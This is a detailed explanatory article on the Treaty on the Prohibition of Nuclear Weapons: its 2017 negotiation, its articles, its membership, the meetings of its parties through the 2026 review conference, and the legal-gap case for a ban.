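More than a dozen states wanted to ban threats to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on such threats. Austria, the treaty's leading sponsor, thought this redundant, as did Malaysia and Switzerland. They argued that a ban on use already implied it, and Austria added that the UN Charter prohibits threats of force. None of the opposing states objected to the principle. Acheson (2017), in *One more week to the nuclear ban*, replied that nuclear-armed states had made threats despite the Charter. Whyte Gómez left the ban on threats out of her second draft, which several delegations regretted, and then chaired two days of closed consultations on the prohibitions. The resulting text, which she presented on 30 June, included it.

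**Testing.** Indonesia and Brazil were among the states that wanted a ban on testing. Austria and Mexico did not support one in March, because the 1996 test-ban treaty already covered the subject. Some delegates also feared that a new ban without the 1996 treaty's worldwide network of sensors would weaken that treaty. Egypt and Cuba wanted the ban to cover subcritical experiments too, in which scientists study weapon materials without setting off a nuclear chain reaction. The conference kept the ban but made its wording more general, dropping the word "explosion" without agreeing on what else counted as a test. Acheson thought the ban might now cover subcritical experiments and computer simulations, while Switzerland objected that the vaguer language could undermine the 1996 norm.

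Cuba and Iran wanted to prohibit states from letting nuclear weapons cross their territory, waters or airspace, and from financing the weapons. Brazil and Mexico, both strong supporters of the treaty, objected that nobody could verify such bans. Malaysia also doubted that states could enforce a ban on transit. Campaigners answered that New Zealand, Austria and the Philippines already had national laws on transit, but both proposals failed. Acheson then urged states to declare that the general ban on assisting prohibited activities covered transit and financing. Relying on the general ban left each party some room to decide whether, for example, a bank's loan to a missile manufacturer counted as assistance.

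The IAEA applies two main levels of inspection in states without nuclear weapons, and negotiators disagreed over which the treaty should require. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. The Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, gives inspectors wider access so that they can also look for undeclared material and activities. Sweden and Switzerland wanted to require the protocol, and Chile and New Zealand later argued for it too. Brazil refused to make a voluntary agreement compulsory. A former American official complained on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) that the treaty's first draft, which required only the comprehensive agreement, "would erase almost 20 years of progress".

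Ireland proposed that each state keep whatever safeguards it already had, without ruling out stronger ones later. This gained wide support, but the June version did not require a state without a safeguards agreement to conclude one. Delegates closed this gap in July by requiring every party to have at least the basic agreement. Parties that already have the Additional Protocol must keep it, but others need not adopt it, an outcome that gave Brazil most of what it wanted.

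On 30 March, Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, a non-proliferation specialist, offered delegates three models for how a nuclear-armed state could join the treaty. The state could disarm before joining, join with a disarmament protocol attached, or negotiate the terms when it joined. The May draft followed the first model, which South Africa had used when it dismantled its arsenal before joining the NPT. Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist, argued that disarmament would be much easier to verify if a state declared its weapons on joining and then let inspectors follow their destruction.

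South Africa itself proposed a version of this in June, and Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among those who favoured letting states join before disarming. The new draft required a state that joined first to take its weapons off operational status at once and to submit, within 60 days, a plan for destroying them. But New Zealand then pointed out that a state could join a treaty banning possession while it still had nuclear weapons. Acheson (2017) noted in *Running through draft two* that a state that disarmed before joining would face much weaker checks than one that joined first. The July text allowed both routes and required verification for each. It also required states that hosted another country's weapons to have them removed, as Austria had wanted.

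Ecuador and Palestine wanted no right to withdraw, and Mexico had proposed in March that no state could leave during an armed conflict or within 15 years of the treaty's entry into force. The draft let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula used in other arms control agreements. On 5 July, when delegates were supposed to be reading final positions into the record, Palestine and South Africa led an attempt to delete this clause. Without it, a state that wanted to leave would have had to show under general treaty law that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal.

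Acheson (2017), in *And the text goes to translation*, reports that most speakers supported deleting the passage on withdrawal and that applause broke out when Whyte Gómez moved to do so. Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Iran, the Philippines, Sweden and a few others resisted, and she went back to the existing text. The majority could have asked for a vote but let the clause stand to keep the adoption on schedule. By then delegates had already lengthened the notice period for withdrawal to a year, and a state at war would remain bound until the conflict ended.

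**Relation to the NPT.** The first draft said that the treaty did not affect the parties' rights and obligations under the NPT. This created a problem for supporters of the ban, because some experts read the NPT as giving its five nuclear-weapon states a temporary right to possess the weapons. Malaysia proposed language modelled on the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, and many states agreed. The new clause protected obligations under other agreements only where they were consistent with the ban. The Netherlands objected that this put the ban treaty above the NPT and asked that all parties be required to belong to the NPT, but it failed on both points.

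The delegates also had the fate of the test-ban treaty in mind when they decided how the new treaty would enter into force. Almost all of them agreed in March that no particular state's ratification should be necessary, so no nuclear-armed state could hold up the treaty. They disagreed only about how many ratifications to require. Austria suggested about 30 and Sweden 80, and the conference settled on 50.

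### The vote of 7 July

On the last morning, Whyte Gómez proposed that the conference adopt the treaty by consensus, to long applause. The Netherlands asked for a vote. It cast the only vote against, 122 states voted in favour, and Singapore abstained after failing to obtain provisions it wanted. Another 13 states did not vote, according to CISP's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

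In its explanation of vote, the Netherlands praised the campaign for drawing attention to disarmament and said that it had negotiated in good faith. It gave three reasons for voting no. First, the prohibitions were incompatible with its commitments as a NATO state. It had proposed a "temporality clause" to reconcile the two, presumably by limiting when the prohibitions would apply, but most delegations found this inconsistent with a ban. Second, it considered the treaty essentially unverifiable, with a safeguards standard too weak for the IAEA to conclude that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Third, it feared that the treaty's meetings would compete with the NPT's review process.

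NATO membership alone would probably have been enough to produce a no vote. But the criticisms of verification did not depend on being in NATO. Switzerland, which is neutral and was one of the 122 states that voted yes, made similar ones. In *Explanation of Vote*, its ambassador, Dallafior (2017), called the treaty deficient because some of its provisions were "not effectively verifiable". She also regretted that delegates had mostly not taken into account the concerns of states, present or absent, that doubted the process.

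### What absence changed

The most obvious effect of the boycott was speed. Delegates negotiated for about four weeks, and some experts called the result a "shotgun treaty", according to World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing*. The core supporters wanted a result in 2017 while they still had political momentum. In the last week, Algeria warned that delegations might not have time to get approval from their capitals. Talks with the nuclear-armed states would almost certainly have taken longer, if only because those states would have had weapons, alliances and military plans to protect.

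The boycott also made the prohibitions broader. The boycotters probably could not have stopped the treaty by attending. With 122 votes in favour, opponents would have needed 62 votes to deny it a two-thirds majority, and Haley had counted fewer than 40 absentees. But they could have had much more influence over particular clauses. Whyte Gómez generally left out proposals that remained in dispute, and half a dozen or so states were enough to save the withdrawal clause. About 40 governments that rely on nuclear deterrence could probably have kept out the ban on threats or obtained exceptions for their alliances. Because they stayed away, the Netherlands sought such an exception alone.

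The strictest rule did not always prevail in the nuclear powers' absence, however. Brazil and Mexico defeated the proposed bans on transit and financing without help from a nuclear-armed state. The boycott may even have weakened the text on safeguards, because many of the absent American allies had accepted the Additional Protocol themselves and would have been natural partners for Sweden and Switzerland against Brazil.

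The boycott also caused practical problems. Many states, including Malaysia, worried about paying for future meetings because the countries that usually bear most of the cost were absent. Egypt, Ecuador and Iran wanted the states that had used or tested nuclear weapons to take the main responsibility for helping victims, but none of those states attended, and the treaty could not oblige them to pay unless they joined.

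The largest gap was in knowledge of the weapons. To verify that a state has destroyed its warheads, inspectors must confirm that each one is real without learning how to build it, and check that the state has not hidden others. Current possessors know most about their own designs, storage and dismantlement, and only they could say what access they would allow. No government at the conference had to consider whether it could accept the inspections it was drafting. South Africa could draw on its experience of giving up a small arsenal, but it had finished dismantling its weapons before international inspectors arrived. Outside specialists also helped. *“Stress Testing” the Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Mukhatzhanova and Berger, 2017) reported on a workshop that examined the draft for weaknesses.

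Several delegations pointed out that the IAEA had neither the mandate nor the capacity to verify the destruction of warheads, so the drafters assigned the task to a "competent international authority" that the parties would designate later. Acheson noted that the July draft did not make clear whether a weapons programme included missiles and aircraft. In *Dealing with disarmament in the prohibition treaty*, Acheson (2017) had suggested deferring more, by leaving all the terms of disarmament to future meetings with any interested nuclear-armed state.

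This approach is defensible because detailed rules written without the possessors might have proved unworkable when one of them wanted to join. The negotiators did not expect the treaty to reduce arsenals quickly, as Mukhatzhanova (2017) explains in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*. They meant it to make nuclear weapons less legitimate and harder to rely on, and for that purpose they needed clear prohibitions more than a complete inspection system. But they also included a disarmament procedure that had not been tested by anyone who would have to follow it.

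## What the treaty says and how it has worked in force

The treaty's twenty articles fill barely three pages of *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of nuclear treaty documents. The longest article deals with a party that has nuclear weapons to give up, a case that has never arisen.

### The prohibitions

Under Article 1, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to:

- develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives
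- transfer them, or control over them, to anyone
- receive them, or control over them, from anyone
- use them or threaten to use them
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits
- seek or accept help in doing it
- let anyone station or deploy them on its territory

Nearly all the parties had already promised under the NPT not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, so much of this list repeats their existing obligations. The new prohibitions mostly concern their dealings with states that have the weapons. NATO members read the NPT as allowing a state to host an ally's bombs as long as the ally keeps control of them, but the ban treaty prohibits this. The clause on assisting and encouraging is broader and could cover joint planning for a nuclear strike, or perhaps a government's endorsement of an alliance's nuclear policy.

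The scope of that clause is debatable. In a 2020 open letter, 56 former leaders and ministers of umbrella states, including two former NATO secretaries-general, argued that their countries could join the treaty and stay in their alliances. They accepted that a party could not help or encourage an ally to use, threaten to use or possess nuclear weapons. On that reading, a country could remain in NATO but would have to leave the alliance's nuclear arrangements.

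The treaty contains no definitions, even of "nuclear weapon", and sets up no court or inspectorate to settle what its terms mean. Article 5 requires each party to enforce the prohibitions at home, with criminal penalties. Article 11 requires parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning to consult each other, and a meeting of the parties may offer to mediate. Outsiders have also interpreted the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) sets out a reading of each prohibition and rates the conduct of 197 states against it, including those that have not joined. Its ratings have no legal force, and Austria, the treaty's leading sponsor, paid for this edition.

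### Safeguards

Article 3 requires parties that have no nuclear weapons to keep whatever IAEA safeguards they had when the treaty took effect for them. Those without a comprehensive agreement have 180 days to start negotiating one and 18 months to bring it into force.

A state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 and then gave them up has to meet a higher standard. Its safeguards agreement must give credible assurance that it has not diverted declared nuclear material and has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors can rarely establish the second point without the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives them, so a former nuclear-armed state would in practice need the protocol or something like it. The higher standard is reasonable because a country that has built nuclear weapons knows how to build them again and may have material that nobody has counted. But the treaty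 requires less of other states, including any that might start a secret programme, than many of its members already accept.

### How a nuclear-armed state would join

Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state disarm and then join, or join and then disarm. The second route is more demanding. If a state taking that route deposits its instrument of accession with the UN secretary-general on 1 January 2027, the treaty takes effect for it 90 days later. Assuming the ten-year limit on destruction also runs from the day the treaty takes effect, the state's duties fall due as follows.

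| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Take all nuclear weapons off operational status immediately |
| 1 May 2027 | Declare to the UN secretary-general that it has nuclear weapons |
| 31 May 2027 | Submit a legally binding plan, with deadlines, for destroying the weapons and dismantling or converting the programme's facilities |
| Next meeting of the parties | Have the plan approved, after negotiating it with a "competent international authority" |
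| April 2037 | Finish destroying the weapons, or by April 2042 with the longest possible extension |
| Within 18 months of starting safeguards talks | Bring an IAEA safeguards agreement into force, then declare that it has met its obligations |

The state would also report to every meeting of the parties until it had finished, and under Article 9 it should pay for both the destruction and the verification.

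A nuclear-armed state that joined the treaty would have to change its military policy on the first day. Article 4 suspends the ban on possession while the state carries out its plan, but not the bans on using the weapons or threatening to use them. The state could own warheads for up to ten years but could not lawfully use them for deterrence, whatever its rivals did. The requirement to remove weapons from "operational status" is less clear. Taking missiles off alert might be enough, or the government might have to store the warheads elsewhere.

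The parties chose the ten-year limit at their first meeting, in 2022, and allowed one extension of up to five years for "unexpected difficulties". Their decision does not specify when the ten years begin. The limit is more realistic for smaller arsenals. A state with about 5,000 warheads, roughly what the United States and Russia each have, would need to dismantle around 500 a year and prove that it had done so. A state with 100 or 200 warheads could probably meet the limit comfortably.

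The procedure breaks down when the state has to negotiate its plan. The state could meet the 60-day deadline by sending the plan to the parties, but it must then negotiate the details with the competent authority, and in March 2025 the parties were still discussing that authority's "future designation". If a nuclear-armed state joins before the parties have chosen an authority, the treaty requires the secretary-general to call an extraordinary meeting to take any decisions needed. That meeting would have to decide who could inspect warheads, with what equipment and under what secrecy rules, while the new party's deadlines were running.

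The IAEA would not automatically fill the gap, because the state need not begin negotiating its new safeguards agreement until it has finished carrying out the plan. The treaty therefore relies on an authority that does not exist during the years of dismantlement.

The parties argued in their 2022 action plan that they did not yet have to designate an authority and that further technical work was the most meaningful way to proceed. This is reasonable, because no nuclear-armed state is close to joining and a standing inspectorate would have nothing to inspect. But a government considering whether to join could not find out who its inspectors would be or what they would ask to see, which adds a large uncertainty to an already difficult decision.

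A state that eliminated its nuclear weapons before joining would not be bound by the ten-year limit or the negotiated plan. It would still have to cooperate with the competent authority, which would verify that the programme was gone. This rule applies only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, so South Africa, which gave up its arsenal decades earlier, joined as an ordinary party.

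A country such as the Netherlands could join the treaty while American nuclear bombs were on its soil, but it would have to get them removed within 90 days, a deadline the parties set in 2022. It would then send the UN secretary-general a declaration that they were gone. The treaty provides nobody to check that declaration, because the competent authority's task covers only the elimination of nuclear programmes.

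### Reservations, withdrawal and other treaties

Article 16 forbids reservations, which are statements that a state can often attach when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a particular clause for itself. An umbrella state therefore cannot exempt its alliance when it joins, nor can a nuclear-armed state exempt threats made in self-defence. Most of the treaty's force as a statement of principle depends on the ban on reservations, but the ban also prevents governments that agree with only some of the treaty from joining just those parts.

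Parties can leave, however, under the "extraordinary events" clause that survived the last week of negotiations, now Article 17. A party judges for itself whether such events have occurred and only has to explain them in its notice. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. A state at war stays bound until the war ends, so a government that waited for a war before giving notice would probably be unable to leave in time to use nuclear weapons lawfully.

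A nuclear-armed state that has joined and is partway through disarming also has the right to withdraw. It could give notice in its third year and leave in its fourth with whatever weapons it still had. Article 4 makes the destruction plan legally binding, but neither it nor the withdrawal article covers what would happen to the plan after the state had gone.

Article 18 preserves a party's obligations under its existing treaties only where they are consistent with the ban. A non-nuclear-weapon state can comply with both the ban and the NPT, because nothing in the NPT obliges it to possess nuclear weapons or rely on them. An alliance treaty is harder to reconcile with the ban, since a duty to take part in nuclear planning would be inconsistent with it and Article 18 would not protect that duty. The five nuclear-weapon states said in a 2018 joint statement that the ban contradicts the NPT.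 The ban treaty's parties have since called the two treaties complementary at each of their first three meetings.

### Entry into force without the nuclear powers

Under Article 15, the treaty would enter into force 90 days after any 50 states had ratified or acceded to it. Guyana, Thailand and the Holy See ratified on 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature. Honduras became the fiftieth state on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021.

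The test-ban treaty of 1996, by contrast, has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. These states are named in an annex, and all had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the work of the Conference on Disarmament. The rule was based on the idea that a test ban would be worth little if a state capable of testing stayed out. But it lets any of the 44 hold up the treaty by not ratifying. In 2025 the parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty, who could do no more than object, called any further delay by the named states "unacceptable".

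If Article 15 had required the nine nuclear-armed states to ratify, the ban treaty would still not be in force, because none of them has joined. The drafters could leave out that requirement because the states that were going to join risked little by being bound first. A government that gives up nuclear testing may worry that a rival will keep testing, so the test-ban treaty protects it by taking effect only after a list of named states has ratified. Mexico and Thailand did not need that protection, since they had renounced nuclear weapons long before 2017. Entry into force is therefore evidence of support among states without nuclear weapons, but it involved no concession by the states that have them.

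### Who has joined

When the review conference opened on 30 November 2026, General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman said the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to a UN report in allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these states are a small majority of the world's countries, unevenly spread across regions.

| Region | Parties | Signed only |
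|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 | 5 |
| Africa | 18 | 16 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 14 | 4 |
| Pacific | 12 | 0 |
| Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 26 |

In Latin America and the Caribbean, only Argentina and Suriname have neither signed nor joined. The five European parties are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See, none of which belongs to NATO. No state that has nuclear weapons, or relies on an ally's for its defence, has joined. Most of the parties already belonged to regional treaties that made Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific nuclear-weapon-free zones, so joining was easier for them than for almost any other state.

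Membership has grown much more slowly since 2022. Fifty-one states had joined by the end of 2020 and 17 more joined in 2021 and 2022, but only seven have joined since. Ghana was the only new party in 2025 and Tonga the only one so far in 2026. Some slowing was inevitable once the most enthusiastic governments had ratified, and Indonesia, which joined in 2024, is a more significant addition than the count suggests. In 2022 the parties deplored efforts by some nuclear-armed states to discourage others from joining.

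The list of signatories suggests that pressure is at most part of the explanation. Eight of the 26 signed on the first day and have still not ratified nine years later. They include Algeria, which spoke in favour of opening the negotiations, and Brazil, which co-wrote the resolution that launched them and won most of what it wanted on safeguards. In some of these countries the obstacle may be a slow parliament or a lack of officials to prepare the legislation. The treaty's parties seem to think so too, since their action plan offers governments technical help with ratification.

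### The meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2025

The treaty has no permanent organisation of its own. Its parties are supposed to meet every two years, and other states may attend as observers if they share the cost. Between meetings, small groups of governments do most of the work.

The parties made the most decisions at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. Besides setting the time limits for disarmament, they adopted the Vienna Action Plan, a list of 50 actions. They created a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 experts, as well as three working groups, on recruiting new member states, helping victims and eliminating weapons. They also asked Ireland and Thailand to look for areas of cooperation with the NPT.

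Many of the 50 actions are modest, such as appointing a contact person within 60 days or raising awareness at conferences, but others require more. States affected by nuclear tests were to assess the damage, draw up national plans with budgets, and share their progress by the following meeting.

The Vienna meeting took place four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at nuclear use. The parties condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit", but did not name Russia. A general condemnation was consistent with the treaty, which bans all such threats, and was probably easier for all the parties to accept. But it put no particular pressure on Russia, whose threats had alarmed them.

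At the second meeting, in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2023, the parties asked Austria to lead consultations on the security concerns of the treaty's members and to report back with evidence that would "challenge the security paradigm based on nuclear deterrence". Critics had often said that supporters of the ban ignored security, and the consultations were an attempt to answer them with arguments about security. The parties also adopted a voluntary form for states to report what they were doing for victims.

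At the third meeting, in New York in March 2025, the parties mainly did preparatory work. They set the dates of the review conference, chose South Africa to preside over it and began a review of the scientific group's mandate. In their declaration they complained that the nuclear-armed states still had more than 12,000 warheads and had made no meaningful reductions since the previous meeting. They also called on those states to keep "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence.

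The three meetings gave the treaty a working routine but did not affect any nuclear weapons, because only states that have or host them could use the disarmament procedure, and none had joined. For existing members, the treaty's most practical obligations are to victims.

### Victims, contaminated land and the question of money

Article 6 requires each party to help people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. They must receive medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and help to take part in social and economic life. Each party must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards cleaning up contaminated areas that it controls. Earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions contain similar duties, but no earlier treaty on nuclear weapons did.

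These duties fall first on the country where the victims live. Kazakhstan, for example, has to care for people harmed by Soviet tests, and Kiribati for people harmed by British and American tests. This seems unfair, and the drafters tried to correct for it in Article 7. Any party "in a position to do so" must assist affected parties, and a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a specific responsibility to help. So far the second rule applies to no one, because the states that carried out the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests are all outside the treaty.

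Somebody else therefore has to pay, and the parties have been discussing an international trust fund since their first meeting. In 2022 they agreed to examine whether one was feasible. In 2023 they promised to consider establishing it at the next meeting "as a priority". In 2025 they aimed to set it up at the review conference, "if feasible", and asked Kazakhstan and Kiribati to lead consultations on its terms.

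Setting up a voluntary trust fund for the treaty does not look especially hard technically. In *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Atwood and Delaflora Cassol outlined three options, drawing on four existing funds, including one that supports the Arms Trade Treaty and another for victims of human trafficking. A voluntary fund can be created without the nuclear-armed states, but its size depends on what donors give, and most of the world's richest countries are not parties to the treaty.

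In the months before the review conference, BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) argued that Articles 6 and 7 would be a key test of the treaty's progress, and that too much attention to procedure could delay real help. The think tank wanted the parties to settle who was responsible for funding and carrying out the work.

### The first review conference

The conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, told delegates that the idea that nuclear weapons could be kept forever and never used "defies credibility". The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February with no successor, and the NPT's review conference had failed in May.

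In December, the ban treaty's parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, Arete News reported. They had all already agreed to the prohibition, so consensus was easier to reach than at the NPT conference in May, where states that have nuclear weapons and states that want to abolish them had to accept the same text. The ban treaty's parties also left the hardest financial question open to reach consensus.

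Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The parties had used similar words in 2022. They also called on all other states to join and committed themselves to dialogue with states outside the treaty. The Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), saw progress on several subjects, including verifying disarmament and helping victims. Kawasaki also highlighted the parties' alarm at talk that normalizes the spread of nuclear weapons, a danger that involves states with and without them.

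The most concrete result was an agreement to establish an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. The parties again deferred the trust fund, so they have not settled how to finance this help over the longer term.

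## The case for a ban first: the legal gap and stigma

Supporters of the ban wrote down most of the case for it between 2013 and 2016, before the treaty had a text. The British campaign group Article 36 (2013) thought that existing arrangements gave too much status and authority to the states with nuclear weapons, and that a ban would help to delegitimise the weapons inside those states. Its paper *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) explained how this could work if no nuclear-armed state took part. *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a longer paper that Article 36 wrote with Reaching Critical Will, sketched the treaty. Both groups were partners in ICAN.

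An American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy had already included outlawing nuclear weapons. Borrie, Caughley and colleagues write in *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, a 2016 guide that Norway, Ireland and Austria helped to fund, that the new idea was to pursue prohibition separately from elimination. In this ban-first approach, states prohibit a weapon before its possessors agree and leave most of the detail of elimination for later. Article 36 accepted that a ban would not guarantee elimination.

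The case for a ban combines a legal argument, that the law lacks a rule it ought to have, with a political one, that adopting the rule would put pressure even on states that reject it. Someone could accept one argument without the other, since the law might have a gap that is not worth closing without the nuclear-armed states, or a ban might change attitudes even if the law already forbade the weapons.

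### The legal gap as an argument

Austria's pledge of December 2014 made the phrase "legal gap" common among diplomats. Put together from the pledge and the campaigners' papers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear explosion in a populated area would cause suffering that nobody could adequately relieve.
2. States have outlawed biological and chemical weapons by treaty because of their unacceptable effects on people.
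3. No treaty outlaws nuclear weapons in the same way.
4. The law should treat weapons with equally unacceptable effects alike.
5. Article VI of the NPT obliges every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to pursue effective measures towards nuclear disarmament.
6. States without nuclear weapons should therefore negotiate the missing prohibition, whether or not the possessors take part.

Lawyers can check whether a prohibition exists, but whether the law should treat nuclear weapons like chemical weapons is a moral and political judgement. Supporters of deterrence think it should not, because they believe nuclear weapons prevent wars. A government could also accept the rest of the argument and still deny that a treaty without the nuclear-armed states would be an "effective measure".

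In *Limited and Lawful Hammers*, Anderson (2016) objected to the common claim that "any use" of nuclear weapons would have catastrophic consequences, because it covers even limited uses. The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to populated areas, as the Austrian pledge did when it described the lack of any capacity to respond. But supporters wanted a ban that applied "under any circumstances", which would include a small explosion far from any city. They can answer that nobody could be sure a limited use would stay limited.

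### What exactly was missing

People used "legal gap" for at least three different absences, and a ban without the possessors would fill them to different degrees.

**No explicit ban on use and possession.** The Norwegian scholars Nystuen and Egeland (2016) defended this version most carefully, in *A ‘Legal Gap’?*. They began with the law of war, which includes the rules on protecting civilians and on unnecessary suffering that the World Court applied in 1996. It also requires armies to take precautions and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. It prohibits widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, although states dispute whether that rule applies to nuclear weapons.

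Nystuen and Egeland concluded that these rules would forbid the use of nuclear weapons in almost every conceivable scenario. Their hard case, a nuclear strike on a submarine far out at sea, came from Judge Schwebel's 1996 dissent. Such a strike might spare civilians, but it could still cause unnecessary suffering, particularly if a less destructive weapon would suffice. Without a specific ban, however, a government could still argue that the strike was lawful, so the gap on use is narrow but real.

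The gap on possession is much wider because, as Nystuen and Egeland pointed out, a duty to disarm does not prohibit possession. Tony Blair told the House of Commons in 2007 that the NPT gave Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. Article 36 quoted this remark as an example of what a ban should change, and Nystuen and Egeland later called it controversial but legally accurate. The legal scholar Dan Joyner, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2016), agreed with them that the gap was real.

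A ban fills this gap only for the states that join it. Article 36 acknowledged that nuclear-armed states outside the treaty would have no more direct legal obligation to disarm than before.

Article 36's *Filling the legal gap* (2015) also listed activities that treaty law did not fully cover, including the transit and deployment of nuclear weapons and assistance with prohibited acts. The regional nuclear-weapon-free zones banned some of these activities for their members, but no global treaty did. A state without nuclear weapons could host an ally's bombs, help to plan their use or invest in the companies that made them.

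States without nuclear weapons could close this gap by themselves, since it concerned their own conduct. But only the umbrella states' conduct mattered. Mexico, for example, was never going to host American bombs, so a promise not to host them changes nothing in practice.

The legal-gap argument that governments developed most fully was that no instrument existed to carry out Article VI of the NPT. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), four of whose members later helped to write the resolution that launched the ban negotiations, made this argument in *Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2014). The coalition noted that grave suspected violations of the NPT's non-proliferation rules could go to the UN Security Council. But 44 years after the treaty entered into force, its parties had not agreed on the "effective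 measures" for disarmament that Article VI requires. As a result, the coalition said, disarmament had come to look like a voluntary activity that the nuclear-weapon states could carry out at their own pace.

The coalition also reasoned from the NPT's original term of 25 years. The treaty's drafters had set no deadline for disarmament, so presumably they expected the nuclear-weapon states either to disarm within that term or to agree on deadlines as part of the effective measures. Michael Rühle, a NATO official whom Nystuen and Egeland quote, held instead that the treaty was supposed to preserve nuclear inequality indefinitely, or at least until 1995, and that Article VI made this "a little easier to bear". The text supports neither reading conclusively. Rühle may well be right about what the nuclear-weapon states intended, but the coalition's reading better explains why other states would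 have accepted the bargain.

The Humanitarian Pledge is closest to this version. Its full text, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, calls on NPT parties to renew their commitment to Article VI and, "to this end", to identify measures that would fill the gap. Borrie and colleagues noted that governments could read this as a promise to fulfil their existing NPT duties, a call for a ban, or anything in between. Supporters have kept using the argument since the treaty entered into force. Speaking for the treaty's members in 2025, South Africa called the legal prohibition "a necessary and effective measure", and in 2026 Austria said that the treaty "gives legal substance to Article VI".

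The New Agenda Coalition had observed that a short ban would still need deadlines, reporting and verification, either in its own text or in later agreements. Such a ban could be a building block or one component of a larger arrangement, but not the complete set of measures.

### Two ways to deny the gap

John Burroughs and Peter Weiss, two lawyers who campaigned for disarmament, denied that the law was deficient. In *Legal Gap or Compliance Gap?* (Arms Control Today, 2015), they argued that existing law already made any use of nuclear weapons unlawful and that the nuclear-weapon states were failing to comply with Article VI. They worried that talk of a legal gap would suggest that using the weapons was currently permitted. They could point to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of June 2015, which treated nuclear weapons as lawful for the United States because the country had accepted no treaty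 rule against using them.

Burroughs and Weiss nevertheless wanted an explicit treaty ban on use, because it would write down a rule they believed already existed, much as legislatures turn common law into statutes. Their dispute with the ban's supporters was therefore partly about how to describe the law. Nystuen and Egeland thought the law could lack a prohibition while some states also failed to carry out their existing duties. But the warning had some force, because if supporters insist that only a new treaty can outlaw nuclear weapons, a state that refuses to join can more easily say the weapons remain lawful for it.

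Defenders of the existing system could deny the gap for a different reason. The states that wrote the NPT knew that five countries had nuclear weapons and chose not to prohibit them from keeping those weapons.

The New Agenda Coalition answered that the non-nuclear parties had given up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament. When the parties extended the NPT in 1995, they extended Article VI too, and in 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This answer shows that the permission to possess nuclear weapons was part of a bargain whose other half was unfinished, though not that possession was already illegal. The word "gap" is slightly misleading if it suggests that lawmakers overlooked nuclear weapons, but the case for a ban does not depend on an oversight, because states can change a rule they once chose.

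### Four routes to a world without nuclear weapons

Before the 2015 review conference, six groups or states submitted papers on nuclear disarmament. Only the New Agenda Coalition's paper dealt with the options for reaching a world without nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Disarmament* (2015) by IALANA, an international association of disarmament lawyers. The coalition listed a full convention, a short ban, a framework of linked agreements and a hybrid of these, without stating a preference. Borrie and colleagues dropped the hybrid and added the step-by-step approach, which most of the nuclear-armed states and their allies favoured. They sorted the four routes by whether prohibition or elimination came first. The routes also depended on the consent of different states.

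| Route | Order | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full convention | Prohibition and elimination in one treaty | Most or all of the nuclear-armed states |
| Framework agreement | Whatever sequence the parties agree on | Varies with each linked agreement |
| Step by step | Elimination, then prohibition | The nuclear-armed states, at almost every step |
| Short ban | Prohibition, then elimination | Only the states that join |

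Civil-society groups drafted a model for a full convention in 1997 and updated it in 2007, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted it to the UN. Under it, states would first take their weapons off alert, then remove them from deployment, separate the warheads from the missiles and aircraft, disable the warheads, and finally remove and deform their cores and put the fissile material under international control. A new agency would verify these steps. In 2014, Cuba proposed a simpler version that would require the destruction of all nuclear weapons within 20 years.

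The model convention offered a complete plan, but none of the nuclear-armed states had seriously supported it, and it could not work without them. In 2013 the General Assembly voted 137 to 28 to call for negotiations on a convention, but it asked that they take place in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block them.

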